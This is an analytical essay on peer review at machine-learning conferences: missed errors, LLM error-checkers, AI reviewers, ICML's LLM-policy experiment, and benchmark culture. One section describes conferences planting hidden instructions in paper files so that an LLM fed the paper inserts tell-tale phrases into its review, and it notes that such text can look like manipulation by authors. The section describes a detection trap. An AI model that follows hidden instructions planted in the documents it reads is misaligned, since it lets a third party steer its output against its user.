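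Hardly any reviewers noticed the flaw. In a talk at Johns Hopkins University, Nihar Shah said that 54 reviewers made no comment on the flawed part, 19 thought it was sound, and one wrote that it looked "really fishy" (Makkuni, 2025, *Nihar Shah on LLMs, peer review and science integrity*).

Those counts add up to 74, five short of the total. Makkuni also attaches them to the variant with the most blatant error, although the 79 reviews in Shah's slides cover the whole experiment. But the gap can't change the result much. If 54 reviewers didn't comment on the flawed part, then 25 did, and 19 of those approved of it. That leaves at most six who questioned it, or seven (9% of 79) if one of the 19 also expressed doubts, as a note on the slides suggests.

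The 19 approvals are arguably worse than the reviews that skipped the flawed section, because a reviewer who calls a flawed section sound gives the area chair a reason to trust it. Among the reviewers who commented on the section, approval was nearly three times as common as doubt, even on the most generous count.

Shah lists generalizability as an important limitation. The experiment used variants of a single paper at a single conference, and the errors ranged from blatant to extremely subtle, so the overall detection rate depends heavily on which errors the team chose. The experiment shows that a major error in a central claim can get past most reviewers, but not how often this happens with errors that authors make by accident.

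Reviewers did better in comparable trials in other sciences, but they still missed most of the inserted problems. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review article on AI systems that do research, summarises controlled trials in which reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses that experimenters had inserted into a manuscript. Training the reviewers helped little.

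These rates are for individual reviewers, but a committee needs only one member to notice an error. If each of four reviewers independently notices a given error with probability q, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − q)⁴.

| Chance that one reviewer notices | Chance that at least one of four notices |
|---|---|
| 1% (one of Shah's 79) | 5% |
| 9% (seven of Shah's 79) | 31% |
| 25% (low end of the other trials) | 68% |
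| 33% (high end of the other trials) | 80% |

The right-hand column is too optimistic. If an error is subtle enough for one reviewer to miss, the next will probably miss it too. A reviewer who does notice it must then persuade an area chair, possibly against three other reviewers who saw nothing wrong, one of whom may have praised the passage.

Reviewers may miss errors partly because the review form asks them to judge soundness together with clarity, significance and originality. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, cite evidence that people assess each criterion less well when they have to assess several at once. A reviewer who misses an error while judging all four criteria might find it if asked to judge only soundness.

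People's ratings of reviews are a poor guide to how good the reviews are. In a 2022 experiment, Shah and several colleagues padded real reviews by copying in the paper's abstract and restating the scores in words. Other researchers gave the padded reviews an average of 4.29 on a seven-point scale and the originals 3.73, although the padding added no new information. Authors who rated reviews of their own papers favoured the positive ones. A conference could therefore collect high ratings for its reviews even if its reviewers missed most of the errors.

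### Mistakes in published papers

Planted errors are artificial, so it also helps to look at authors' own mistakes that reviewers let through. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, to search for such mistakes in 2,500 published papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR).

The search had two main steps. GPT-5 read a paper and listed its objective mistakes, such as wrong calculations, invalid derivations and contradictions between the text and a table. A second run of GPT-5 then checked each item, discarded those it classed as false alarms, and marked the potentially substantive ones. Bianchi and colleagues instructed GPT-5 in both steps to ignore matters of judgement, including novelty, experimental design and writing quality.

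| Venue | Papers | Average flagged mistakes per paper | Change in that average | Papers with a potentially substantive mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR, 2018–2025 | 1,600 | 4.49 | 4.1 to 5.2 | 23.8% |
| NeurIPS, 2021–2025 | 500 | 4.68 | 3.8 to 5.9 | 30.8% |
| TMLR, 2022–2025 | 400 | 5.28 | 5.0 to 5.5 | 36.0% |

The checker flagged mistakes in all but 19 of the 2,500 papers. More than half of the flagged mistakes were in mathematics or formulas. This is evidence against the idea that reviewers verify proofs, though many of these mistakes were probably misprints that a reader could easily correct.

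The potentially substantive mistakes matter more for premise 2, and about 27% of the papers contained at least one. Bianchi and colleagues define the category broadly, as mistakes that could change some of a paper's results, alter how readers interpret the findings, or confuse a typical reader in a way that isn't obvious. For example, a 2018 ICLR paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when it was about 0.3 million, though the method might work just as well. A 2021 ICLR paper claimed to prove that a procedure never gives two different graphs the same representation. The proof assumed that if the final outputs matched, the individual nodes must match too, which doesn't follow. The theorem could still be true, but the proof is invalid.

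Bianchi and colleagues, who built the checker, tested it themselves by going through 316 of its flags by hand, and confirmed 263 (83%) as real mistakes. They marked 86 of these as potentially substantive and the checker marked 76, with 62 marked by both. By the human count, about a third of the confirmed mistakes were potentially substantive, but that share would be lower in a typical paper because all 60 papers in this test had at least one flag of that kind.

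The team also tested how many mistakes the checker missed by planting 90 in copies of five of their own papers. The checker found 60% of them. If both rates held across the whole sample, about 3.9 of the average 4.66 flags per paper would be real mistakes, and the true number of mistakes per paper would be closer to 6.5. This is only a rough estimate, since planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

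The share of papers affected is the more useful figure for judging a researcher by their publications. If 27% of papers are affected, a researcher with forty accepted papers would have about eleven with a flagged mistake that might be substantive. Most of these mistakes would probably not overturn the paper's main result, but a reader couldn't tell from acceptance alone which papers had them.

### What the rise in mistakes does not prove

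Flagged mistakes at NeurIPS rose by 55% in four years, but the audit can't establish that reviewers became more careless.

One possible cause is that the files grew longer. NeurIPS began requiring authors to put appendices in the same file as the main text in 2024 and 2025, which gave the checker more text to find mistakes in. Bianchi and colleagues repeated the NeurIPS analysis on the first ten pages of each paper and still found an increase, so appendices can't be the whole explanation. However, ten pages of a recent paper might contain more equations than ten pages of an older one.

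The checker may also have raised more false alarms on recent papers. It had no search tool and caught the misstated dataset using what it had learned in training. Xi and colleagues put GPT-5's knowledge cutoff at the end of September 2024. If a 2025 paper correctly described a dataset or model that appeared after that date, the checker could wrongly flag the description as an error. Bianchi and colleagues report the share of false alarms only for their sample as a whole, so the share could be higher in recent years.

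The most serious problem is that the audit includes only published papers. If authors under pressure submitted more faulty work each year, the number of mistakes in accepted papers would rise even if reviewers caught the same proportion as before. Measuring what review contributes would require running the same checker on the rejected papers, or on each paper before and after review.

A much smaller audit, *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments* (2019), found errors or inconsistencies in 22 of 49 papers that used machine learning to predict which parts of a program contain bugs. Error rates were not much lower in the more clearly peer-reviewed literature. The sample was small, not random and limited to one narrow area, so this is only weak evidence that review removes few such errors.

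### Invented references

Language models sometimes cite papers that don't exist, and authors who use them to write may not notice. According to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*, the AI detection company GPTZero checked 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025. It confirmed at least 100 invented references in 51 of them. At least three reviewers had read each paper.

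GPTZero found invented references in only about 1% of the papers checked, and an invented reference doesn't make a theorem false or an experiment invalid. Authors also prepare a final version after acceptance, so some of the references may have been added after review. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such cases.

Whether a cited work exists is among the easiest facts in a paper to check, since it takes a minute and no expertise. Reviewers seldom check it, because they assume good faith and spend their time on the method. They make the same assumption about much that they can't easily check, such as whether the authors ran an experiment as described.

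### What review does filter out

An audit of accepted papers counts only the failures of review, because it excludes the faulty papers that reviewers rejected. The strongest argument for review is that it keeps out many such papers.

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence traced all 414 accepted papers and 680 of the 1,264 rejected ones, and compared the reviewers' scores with the number of citations each paper had received since. They used the logarithm of the citation count so that a few famous papers would not dominate. The correlation between scores and citations was 0.22 among the rejected papers and 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero, among the accepted ones. They conclude that reviewers in 2014 were good at identifying weak papers but not strong ones.

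The second half of that conclusion is less secure than it looks. Accepted papers nearly all have high scores, so their scores vary too little to predict much, even if scores would separate strong papers from weak ones across the full range. The first half needs qualifying too. A correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in citations, and the most cited rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. But Cortes and Lawrence could not find 584 of the rejected papers. If many of those were weak papers that their authors abandoned, the traced papers understate how well reviewers recognised weak work.

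Reviewers in 2014 also judged, yes or no, whether each paper might have a major impact. These judgements had a correlation of 0.16 with the citations of accepted papers. The reviewers' confidence in their own reviews had a higher correlation, 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers are more confident about clearly written papers, and that clear papers attract more citations.

If so, the example also shows why citations are a poor measure of whether a paper's claims are true. Researchers cite a paper because they use its dataset, because it came first, because they can understand it, or because they think it is wrong. A sound paper on a question few people care about may get almost no citations. The 2014 follow-up therefore supports the claim that reviewers can recognise papers the field will ignore, which is useful for choosing a conference programme, but it provides little evidence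 about whether they can recognise false ones.

The 2021 experiment offers more direct evidence. Beygelzimer and colleagues found four papers that one committee had accepted and in which the other found a fatal flaw. Reviewers do sometimes catch fatal flaws, but in each of these cases a full committee of the same conference had missed one. The four papers make up 1.3% of the 302 different papers accepted by at least one committee. That is a minimum, because the experiment could not detect flaws that both committees missed.

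Premise 2 holds in a weak form. Reviewers keep out some badly wrong papers, and an accepted paper is probably more reliable than a randomly chosen submission, although nobody has measured by how much. The premise fails if it means that reviewers have verified an accepted paper's claims. The strongest reason to doubt that they have, although the test involved few papers, is that Shah's team planted the errors where a conscientious reviewer should have looked.

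### How well AI systems find errors

Shah also gave the three flawed variants to GPT-4, an OpenAI model now several generations old. It found one error every time, sometimes found another when the researchers directed it towards the right passage, and never found the third. This is a rare case in which people and a model were tested on the same errors, and even GPT-4 caught one of them more reliably than the reviewers caught errors overall.

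Later tests were much larger. In November 2025, Xi and colleagues reported testing language models on 713 flawed versions of papers accepted at ICML 2025. Each version contained an error, inserted by a language model, that invalidated a key claim. The best model tested, GPT-5, flagged the passage with the error 39.1% of the time when allowed up to ten guesses per paper, and 19.2% of the time when allowed three.

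A year later, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) reported far higher scores in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They planted 180 errors in 15 machine learning preprints and 177 in astrophysics preprints, with no more than four in any copy. They chose papers that appeared after the models' training data ended. With detailed instructions, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found 81% of the errors in the machine learning papers. It found 91% of the errors in both mathematics and numbers, but only 58% of the cases in which a paper misdescribed a work it cited.

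The jump from 39% to 81% somewhat exaggerates the progress, because the two tests used different kinds of errors. Xi and colleagues inserted only errors that broke a key claim, while Zubeldia and colleagues inserted errors ranging from typos and slips in the second decimal place to glaring contradictions. They also ran the systems on clean copies, and for most systems, fewer than 10% of the objections were false alarms.

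Instructions made a large difference to some models. In the astrophysics papers, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12% of the errors when asked in one sentence to write a referee report, and 37% with detailed instructions. GPT-5.5 found about 60% either way. Two smaller models that other researchers had tuned for reviewing found less than 3% of the errors in machine learning papers, though one was trained on about 79,000 ICLR and NeurIPS reviews. Imitating conference reviews was evidently not enough to teach a model to find errors, but both models were far less capable than GPT-5.5 before that training, which may explain their low scores.

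Results in psychology were a little lower. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten papers after the models found nearly all the errors in an easier first set. The best system, again GPT-5.5, found 71 for about 30 cents per paper. It made 512 comments in total, about 51 per paper, and Litvak did not measure how many of the comments that didn't identify planted errors were justified. An area chair who received that many comments on every submission would need help sorting them.

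In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. They found both serious criticisms and misunderstandings in the AI reviews.

One scientist wrote that a single criticism from Claude, Anthropic's model, was enough to reject a paper, because the paper's core claim did not match its results. Another scientist thought Gemini had missed the point of a paper, which may have been to come close to an existing method's accuracy at lower cost. In a third paper, Claude and a human reviewer each caught a different labelling error, which is a reason to use both kinds of reviewer.

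Adding more AI reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. Litvak found that all the systems together caught 93 of the 100 errors, far more than the best single system did. But *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a panel of nine model judges whose errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth only about two independent votes. Such a panel is much like the two committees with the benchmark rule, whose agreement was no evidence that they were right.

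The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all made by deleting something from the paper. In one case, Litvak removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, along with the details of their preregistration (a plan recorded publicly before collecting data). Without these, a reader can't tell whether the researchers tried many analyses and reported the one that worked. A machine learning paper can have the same fault if it describes only the best of twenty versions of an experiment. Nothing in the paper is wrong, so a reviewer has to think to ask about what is missing.

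Reviewers can't find some false results by reading the paper. Large replication projects reproduced 36% of the results they tested in psychology and 61% in experimental economics, and a result may fail to replicate even if every calculation in the paper is correct. Repeating the work can reveal problems that reading does not. When an AI agent tried to reproduce selected calculations from 111 published papers in computational physics, it raised substantive concerns about roughly two fifths of them.

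## How growth and language models have changed reviewing

NeurIPS last compared two committees in 2021, when it had 9,122 submissions and people still wrote nearly all the reviews. Machine learning conferences are much larger now, and many reviewers use LLMs. People often complain that overload has made acceptance more arbitrary. If so, recent acceptances are less informative than the 2021 experiment suggests.

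### The growth in submissions

| Conference | Earlier count | Later count | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 9,467 (2020) | 21,575 (2025) | 2.3 times in five years |
| ICML | 6,538 (2023) | 24,661 (2026) | 3.8 times in three years |
| ICLR | 19,525 (2026) | 55,972 (2027) | 2.9 times in one year |

The ICLR 2027 figure is the least certain. It comes from a table that Denny Zhou posted on social media. Hiemstra (2026) shared the table and rounded the number up to 60,000. The 2027 figure may include submissions that ICLR will discard as invalid, whereas the 2026 figure does not. According to Zhou, ICLR received more submissions for 2027 than for all its previous years combined.

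Nearly all the growth at NeurIPS is recent. The conference had only 10,411 submissions in 2022, according to Paper Copilot, a website that compiles conference statistics. ChatGPT, released at the end of that year, drew people into the field and made papers easier to write, but submission counts don't show how much each effect contributed.

The ICML chairs partly blame AI tools. Agarwal and colleagues describe a growing number of "thinly sliced contributions", meaning many papers from the same authors with small variations on one theme. ICML now treats all of an author's simultaneous submissions as prior work, so related ones must cite and discuss each other.

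Papers written mostly by LLMs are a minority. Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI text, classed more than half the text as AI-written in only 9% of ICLR 2026 submissions, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). The position track at NeurIPS 2026 required people to write a substantial part of each paper. NeurIPS asked authors for evidence of human involvement in 123 submissions, or 12.7%, which implies that the track received about 970.

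### How much each reviewer has to read

At ICLR 2026, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, or 4.2 each. At ICML 2026, 17,310 main-track reviewers wrote 90,822 reviews, or 5.2 each. The ICLR total probably includes reviews of papers that authors later withdrew, because counting those papers gives about four reviews per paper, the usual number, while counting only the 13,763 papers that reached a decision gives 5.5.

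Reviewing four or five papers in a few weeks is a heavy but manageable load for someone with another job. The load stays at this level because the conferences recruit authors as reviewers, so more submissions bring more potential reviewers. If ICLR received 55,972 submissions, it would need about 52,000 reviewers to keep the workload at its 2026 level. With only the 18,054 reviewers it had in 2026, each would have to write twelve reviews.

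Growth therefore changes the makeup of the reviewer pool more than each reviewer's workload. If ICLR did recruit 52,000 people, at least 65% would not have reviewed for it in 2026, even if every reviewer from that year returned. Some would have experience from NeurIPS or ICML, but those conferences are growing and need new reviewers too.

### Newcomers, mismatches and conscripts

Because of this expansion, the chairs of NeurIPS 2025 had to choose more area chairs from people who had nominated themselves, so more area chairs were new to the job. The chairs also saw submissions on a wider range of subjects, from statistical physics to psychology. Even experienced reviewers struggled with some new topics, because few people were yet expert in them.

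Fraud made it harder to match papers with suitable reviewers. Some researchers had formed collusion rings, in which people arrange to review one another's papers favourably, and others had created fake reviewer accounts. NeurIPS responded by relying less on reviewers' bids and more on matching software. The chairs think this introduced different errors, but they considered those acceptable because the change made collusion harder.

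Many reviewers also have little choice about serving. ICML requires authors to nominate a reviewer for each paper. With some exceptions, it also requires authors with four or more submissions to review or serve in another organising role. It can desk-reject all the papers of a reviewer or area chair who fails in these duties. NeurIPS rejected 11 papers in 2025 because a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer.

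Compulsory reviewing is fair, since people whose submissions create reviewing work have to share it, and without it the load per reviewer would be much higher. But the threat of punishment is better at making reviewers punctual than careful. A reviewer who wants only to avoid punishment only has to write a review that an area chair won't flag, which takes much less effort than checking a proof. ICML also rewards the best quarter of its reviewers with free registration.

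In 2025, the NeurIPS chairs also noticed that some reviewers raised their scores just to end a long exchange with the authors, then stayed silent or criticised the paper in the private discussion. An author would reasonably read the higher score as a change of mind, and so would a researcher using the final scores to measure how far reviewers agreed.

Area chairs can correct for this. NeurIPS rejected some highly rated papers after area chairs found serious problems that the reviewers had missed. The authors could not reply to these objections because another round of responses would have taken weeks, and the schedule had no room for it.

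All these mechanisms are plausible, and the chairs who reported them ran the review process. But the chairs did not measure how many decisions any of these mechanisms changed.

### How many reviews come from LLMs

Pangram also examined about 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026. It classed 21% as fully AI-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half. A similar test on reviews from ICLR 2022 had labelled nearly all of them fully human-written.

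Detectors are least reliable at the distinction that matters most here, between reviews an LLM wrote and reviews a person wrote and then polished with an LLM. Kim and colleagues cite a test on 50,156 reviews in which five detectors often classed polished reviews as LLM-written. A detector can therefore fail to distinguish a reviewer who read the paper closely but needed help with English from one who never opened it.

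In 2026, ICLR let reviewers use LLMs but required them to disclose that use and held them responsible for whatever they posted. It ran two detectors over every review, told area chairs which reviews both detectors had marked as entirely LLM-generated, and left the chairs to judge the quality of those reviews.

Most studies of how LLMs affect reviewing also have to infer LLM use from finished text. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from the three conferences to see whether LLM-assisted reviews judge LLM-assisted papers differently. A difference in scores would not necessarily be caused by the LLM, because reviewers who use LLMs may differ from those who don't, and they may use them more on certain papers.

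### The ICML 2026 experiment

Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by randomising the rules people reviewed under. ICML 2026 had two policies for its main track. The conservative policy banned LLMs at every stage, apart from incidental use in tools such as search engines and spell checkers. Under the permissive policy, reviewers could use LLMs to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to judge the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, or draft the review.

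Authors could insist on the conservative policy, and they did so for 7,041 papers. They accepted either policy for the other 16,877. ICML randomly chose 10% of this second group, 1,686 papers, and gave them only reviewers who were under the conservative policy. The remaining 15,191 stayed under the permissive policy, although some of their reviewers were under the conservative one.

| Outcome | Moved to the conservative policy | Left under the permissive policy |
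|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Mean score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Mean reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Mean review length (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 |

Only the difference in length, about 7%, is large enough to notice. Area chairs also rated the reviews of permissive-policy papers slightly higher, by 0.08 on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Kim and colleagues found that adjusting for length removed half of that advantage, which fits the earlier finding that people rate padded reviews higher.

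A second randomisation assigned policies only to reviewers who had said they would accept either one and whose assigned papers all allowed LLM use. ICML put 1,008 of them under the conservative policy and 912 under the permissive one. Kim and colleagues then compared reviews of the same paper, using the 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each group. The average difference in score was 0.002 points. Permissive-policy reviews were 199 characters longer, and the area chairs' ratings did not differ.

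Not all reviewers followed ICML's LLM policies. After reviewing ended, Kim and colleagues surveyed reviewers and area chairs anonymously and received 1,486 responses. Of the reviewers under the conservative policy, 22.5% admitted using an LLM. Of those under the permissive policy, 36.5% admitted at least one use that it explicitly forbade. Both figures could be too low, because people may hide rule-breaking even in an anonymous survey, and the survey excluded reviewers ICML had already caught.

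Reviewers who acknowledged inappropriate or doubtful LLM use often blamed their workload, a lack of time, or uncertainty about what the rules allowed. One wrote that the LLM may have influenced them "to change the final judgment". Among LLM users, 76% said the tools had improved their reviews, and about the same share said they had saved time.

### Why the null result doesn't clear LLMs

This experiment does not show that LLMs make no difference to reviewing, because ICML randomised the policy, and the policy changed only some reviewers' behaviour. Reviewers who would have used an LLM under both policies, or under neither, contribute nothing to the difference between the groups. Reviewers determined to have an LLM do the whole review were probably present in both groups, so their effect on scores would cancel out.

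Some arithmetic gives an idea of how much this matters. If the policy affects scores only by changing whether reviewers use an LLM, then

effect of the policy = change in the share of reviews using an LLM × effect of using one

Among the randomised reviews, Pangram classed 51.8% of those under the conservative policy as wholly or partly AI-generated, compared with 64.6% under the permissive policy, so the policy changed the share by only about 13 percentage points. Kim and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of −0.067 to 0.071 for the policy's effect on scores. Dividing both ends by the difference in share (0.128) gives a range of −0.52 to 0.55 for the effect of using an LLM. An effect of half a point would be large on a six-point scale where papers' average scores have a standard deviation of only about 0.7.

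The survey suggests a much narrower range. In it, 91.5% of permissive-policy reviewers reported using an LLM, compared with 22.5% of conservative-policy reviewers, and dividing by this gap of 0.69 gives a range of about −0.10 to 0.10. However, many respondents had chosen their policy, so the gap was probably smaller among randomised reviewers. Pangram can't detect LLM use by reviewers who used it only to understand the paper. How much the experiment rules out depends on which measure is more accurate and which kind of LLM use is being considered.

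Equal averages can also hide changes in individual decisions. If LLMs led reviewers to overrate some papers and underrate others by the same amount, the mean score would stay the same. The acceptance rate is even less informative, since a conference that accepted 27% of submissions by lottery would have the same rate under both policies. Kim and colleagues did not test whether the same papers would be accepted under both policies, or whether reviewers caught more errors under one than the other.

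LLM use could have improved error detection. About 41% of reviewers under the permissive policy said they had used an LLM to check technical correctness, which the policy neither explicitly allowed nor forbade. Models have done far better than human reviewers at finding planted errors, so checking correctness may be one of their most valuable uses. But the policy prohibited reviewers from asking an LLM to identify a paper's weaknesses. That rule protects human judgement, but it also limits reviewers' use of a tool that could show them what they missed.

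### Hidden instructions and 497 rejected papers

ICML enforced the ban by hiding an instruction in each submission's file, invisible to a human reader, to include two randomly chosen phrases in the review. If a reviewer gave the file to an LLM and pasted in its answer, the phrases would usually appear. The organisers drew them from a dictionary of 170,000, so a chance match was extremely unlikely, and a person checked every flagged review.

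The trap caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use LLMs. Of those people, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, who were reviewing on behalf of a submission of their own. ICML desk-rejected the 497 papers concerned. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues stress that they were punishing reviewers for breaking the agreement and had not judged the quality of the reviews.

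The 506 reviewers caught were less than 5% of those under the conservative policy, far below the 22.5% who admitted in the survey to using an LLM. This gap is expected because the trap catches only careless reviewers. It usually misses those who rewrite the LLM's answer or use the LLM only to understand the paper.

If the 497 papers were typical submissions, about 130 would otherwise have been accepted. The 497 were only 2% of submissions, so rejecting them hardly affects what a long publication record indicates. But they were rejected for something other than the papers themselves, and their co-authors may have done nothing wrong.

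NeurIPS forbade reviewers to upload papers to chatbots because this breaches confidentiality, and in 2026 it adopted a similar trap, hiding instructions in papers to catch reviewers who did so. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, found a hidden instruction and initially rejected the paper because he assumed that its authors had planted it to manipulate LLM reviews. He withdrew the objection only when he found hidden instructions in a second paper. NeurIPS told reviewers who reported the instructions not to penalise the papers, but this guidance couldn't reach a reviewer who noticed an instruction and didn't report it.

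### Using an LLM to improve reviews

ICLR had already tried a different approach in 2025, using an LLM to comment on the review instead of the paper. Thakkar and colleagues ran a randomised trial of this feedback on more than 20,000 reviews. Kim and colleagues report that 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews. The revised reviews were longer, and assessors who did not know which version they were reading found them more informative.

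The blind assessment makes this stronger evidence than reviewers' own belief that LLMs help them, but it measured only how useful a review seems to a reader. A vague complaint can be made specific and still be wrong. Nearly three quarters of the reviewers also left their reviews unchanged. In later surveys and interviews, some of the reviewers valued the efficiency of LLMs but worried about fairness and accountability.

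### The identity leak at ICLR 2026

A single technical failure can also do more damage at a larger conference. ICLR, like the other two conferences, runs its reviewing on a website called OpenReview. During the discussion period for the 2026 conference, somebody exploited a flaw in the site to collect the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large share of the submissions, and released them. Reports of threats, harassment and attempted collusion followed immediately. Some reviewers felt pressured to change their scores.

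The flaw had existed for three weeks, since the authors' response period began, so the organisers could not be sure which score changes were honest. They reset every score to its value before the authors' responses, froze the discussion and gave each paper a new area chair. The new area chairs had to read any discussion that had taken place and estimate how it would have ended.

ICLR considers the remedy effective because reviewers' opinions were related to acceptance much as in earlier years. This shows that the new area chairs used the scores in the usual way, but not that they reached the decisions a normal discussion would have produced. The loss may have been small on average, since author responses and discussion barely brought the two committees' scores closer together in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. Still, ICLR erased the increase for any author whose reply had persuaded a reviewer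 to raise a score.

### Has review become more arbitrary?

Reviewing doesn't necessarily get noisier as a conference grows. The two NeurIPS experiments showed no sign that noise increased between 2014 and 2021, and Huang found no robust trend at ICLR up to 2025.

That evidence does not settle how reviewing has changed since 2021. The experiment that year came before the recent surge in submissions and before reviewers had chatbots. Huang's estimates include the years of heavy LLM use, but they come from simulated committees.

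The NeurIPS chairs believe that their 2025 decisions upheld the standards of earlier years, citing a normal acceptance rate of 24.5% and decisions that generally matched the reviewers' scores. Neither fact is much evidence of consistency, because the chairs decide how many papers to accept, and decisions can follow the scores closely even if another set of reviewers would have scored the papers differently.

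Complaints about unfair rejection could become more common even if reviewing had not changed. NeurIPS rejected about 6,800 submissions in 2021 and about 16,300 in 2025, counting withdrawals. If another committee would have accepted 15% of these in each year, the rate found in the 2021 experiment, the number of papers rejected by bad luck rose from about 1,000 to about 2,400.

LLMs make future measurements harder to interpret, because they could raise agreement between committees without improving their judgement. If the scores of any two reviewers correlate at 0.26, the estimate for NeurIPS in 2021, then the average scores of two committees of four correlate at 0.58. If the same LLM replaces one reviewer on each committee, the correlation rises to 0.69, about the same as for two committees of six human reviewers. This assumes that the LLM gives a paper the same score both times and agrees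 with the human reviewers no better than they agree with one another.

The committees in this example agree more often because they share the LLM's opinion, including its mistakes, not because they know more about the paper. The effect would be smaller in practice because real reviewers use different models and edit the results. Still, some respondents to the ICML survey worried that LLMs would make reviewers' perspectives less diverse. If a new two-committee experiment found more agreement than in 2021, that would not necessarily mean that reviews had become more accurate.

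The claim that overload has made review more arbitrary is therefore unproven. It has plausible mechanisms behind it but no clear measured rise.

### What NeurIPS changed in 2026

NeurIPS focused its reforms on area chairs, whose judgement largely determines the programme. That year it introduced early reports, or first meta-reviews, which area chairs write before authors respond. NeurIPS tells the chairs that these reports are in effect promises about what happens next. If all the reviewers have deep concerns and the area chair agrees, the chair should warn the authors that they can save the paper only by showing that the reviewers badly misread it, not by listing more strengths. For papers with a better chance, the authors can ignore any concern that the report leaves out.

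An early report from the area chair on a paper's critical concerns could shorten the exchanges that had led tired reviewers to raise their scores. It also gives the area chair's early opinion more influence, since the reviewers see the report before their final discussion. If two area chairs would pick different concerns as critical, early reports could make two committees disagree more. NeurIPS tried to limit such differences by holding forums before the submission deadline, where area chairs discussed the standards of their own subfields.

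NeurIPS also extended its penalties to area chairs. Area chairs who are late with their reports, and their co-authors, must wait to see the reviews of their own submissions, in the worst case until two days before the deadline for responding. For very poor work, the conference can reject an area chair's own papers or ban them from taking part in future.

NeurIPS set up an experiment on reviewing with LLMs for reviewers and authors who agreed to take part. For each paper, it randomly assigns a participating reviewer to work unassisted, to use an LLM built into OpenReview with minimal guidance, or to use it with more structured guidance. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing how the reviewers produced them.

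NeurIPS improves on ICML's design by recording everything reviewers type into its LLM and all of its replies, so the investigators can study what reviewers did with it as well as what they were allowed to do. They still can't see whether an unassisted reviewer privately uses another chatbot, and area chairs may again prefer longer reviews. NeurIPS has so far published the design but no results.

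## What reviewers reward and the place of benchmarks

Reviewers may reject a paper even if they find no errors in it, because they also consider what it contributes. A contribution is something new to the field, usually a method, experimental result, proof or dataset, and reviewers judge whether it is sound, novel and significant. Carefully repeating a known experiment and getting the same result is sound work, but few reviewers would think it contributes much.

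NeurIPS tells reviewers that originality doesn't require a new method and that new insight into existing methods is just as valuable. In practice, reviewers seem to apply a narrower standard. *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review*, a 2026 study, includes criteria that summarise a set of reviews. In those reviews, novelty, or being first to tackle a problem, was a primary reason for acceptance, and a perceived lack of novelty was among the most common reasons for rejection. The criteria also cover whether the results clearly beat the state of the art (the best results published so far) and whether the baselines (the existing methods used for comparison) are weak. A researcher who wants an acceptance has good reason to propose something new and show that it scores higher than earlier methods.

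### How a benchmark score became the standard proof

Language researchers once judged each other's systems by watching demonstrations. One senior academic interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remembered the performance metric as "Oh my God it does that?" Interviewees also recalled a community so small that everybody knew each other, and funding from DARPA, the American military's research agency, that required no deliverables.

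*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes how DARPA needed a way to tell whether researchers were making progress after the field had promised more than it delivered and funding had been cut. In the late 1980s, DARPA adopted the Common Task Framework, which *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji et al., 2021) traces to Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA. The framework addressed an old criticism that attractive theories were distracting researchers from performance.

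Modern benchmarks follow the same plan. The organisers choose a task, such as transcribing recorded speech, and release examples for training. They set aside other examples for testing and choose a formula for scoring a system's answers. Any group can then train a system, run it on the test examples and report its score. Readers can compare two groups' scores without understanding how either system works.

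Benchmark scores suit a conference reviewer with five papers to read in four weeks. Checking a long proof can take days, while reading a table of scores takes minutes. Scores can be compared across papers, including papers the reviewer has never read, and they are harder to dispute than a judgment about whether an idea is elegant. Benchmarks also help authors. *More than Marketing?* (2024) recounts how frequent scoring let researchers make a change, measure the effect and try again, and how well-defined goals made the field easier to enter.

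*NIPS - Not Even Wrong?* (2018) examined NeurIPS papers and found that almost all reported experiments comparing methods. But the vast majority lacked an uninformed baseline, a method that ignores its input and, for example, always gives the most common answer. Without one, readers can tell which method did best but not whether any of them beat guessing.

The reward for novelty can also make papers less informative. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) compares two papers that report the same improvement. One presents a simple idea that worked and two that didn't. The other combines three ideas but includes no ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time to see which ones matter). The second paper is less informative but looks more inventive. Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that reviewers ask themselves, "Might I have accepted this paper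 if the authors had done a worse job?"

### What highly cited papers say they value

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, studied how authors justify their work. They read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They marked every sentence that presented a property of the research as desirable, starting from a list of ethical principles and adding values as they found them. They annotated more than 3,500 sentences and identified 59 values.

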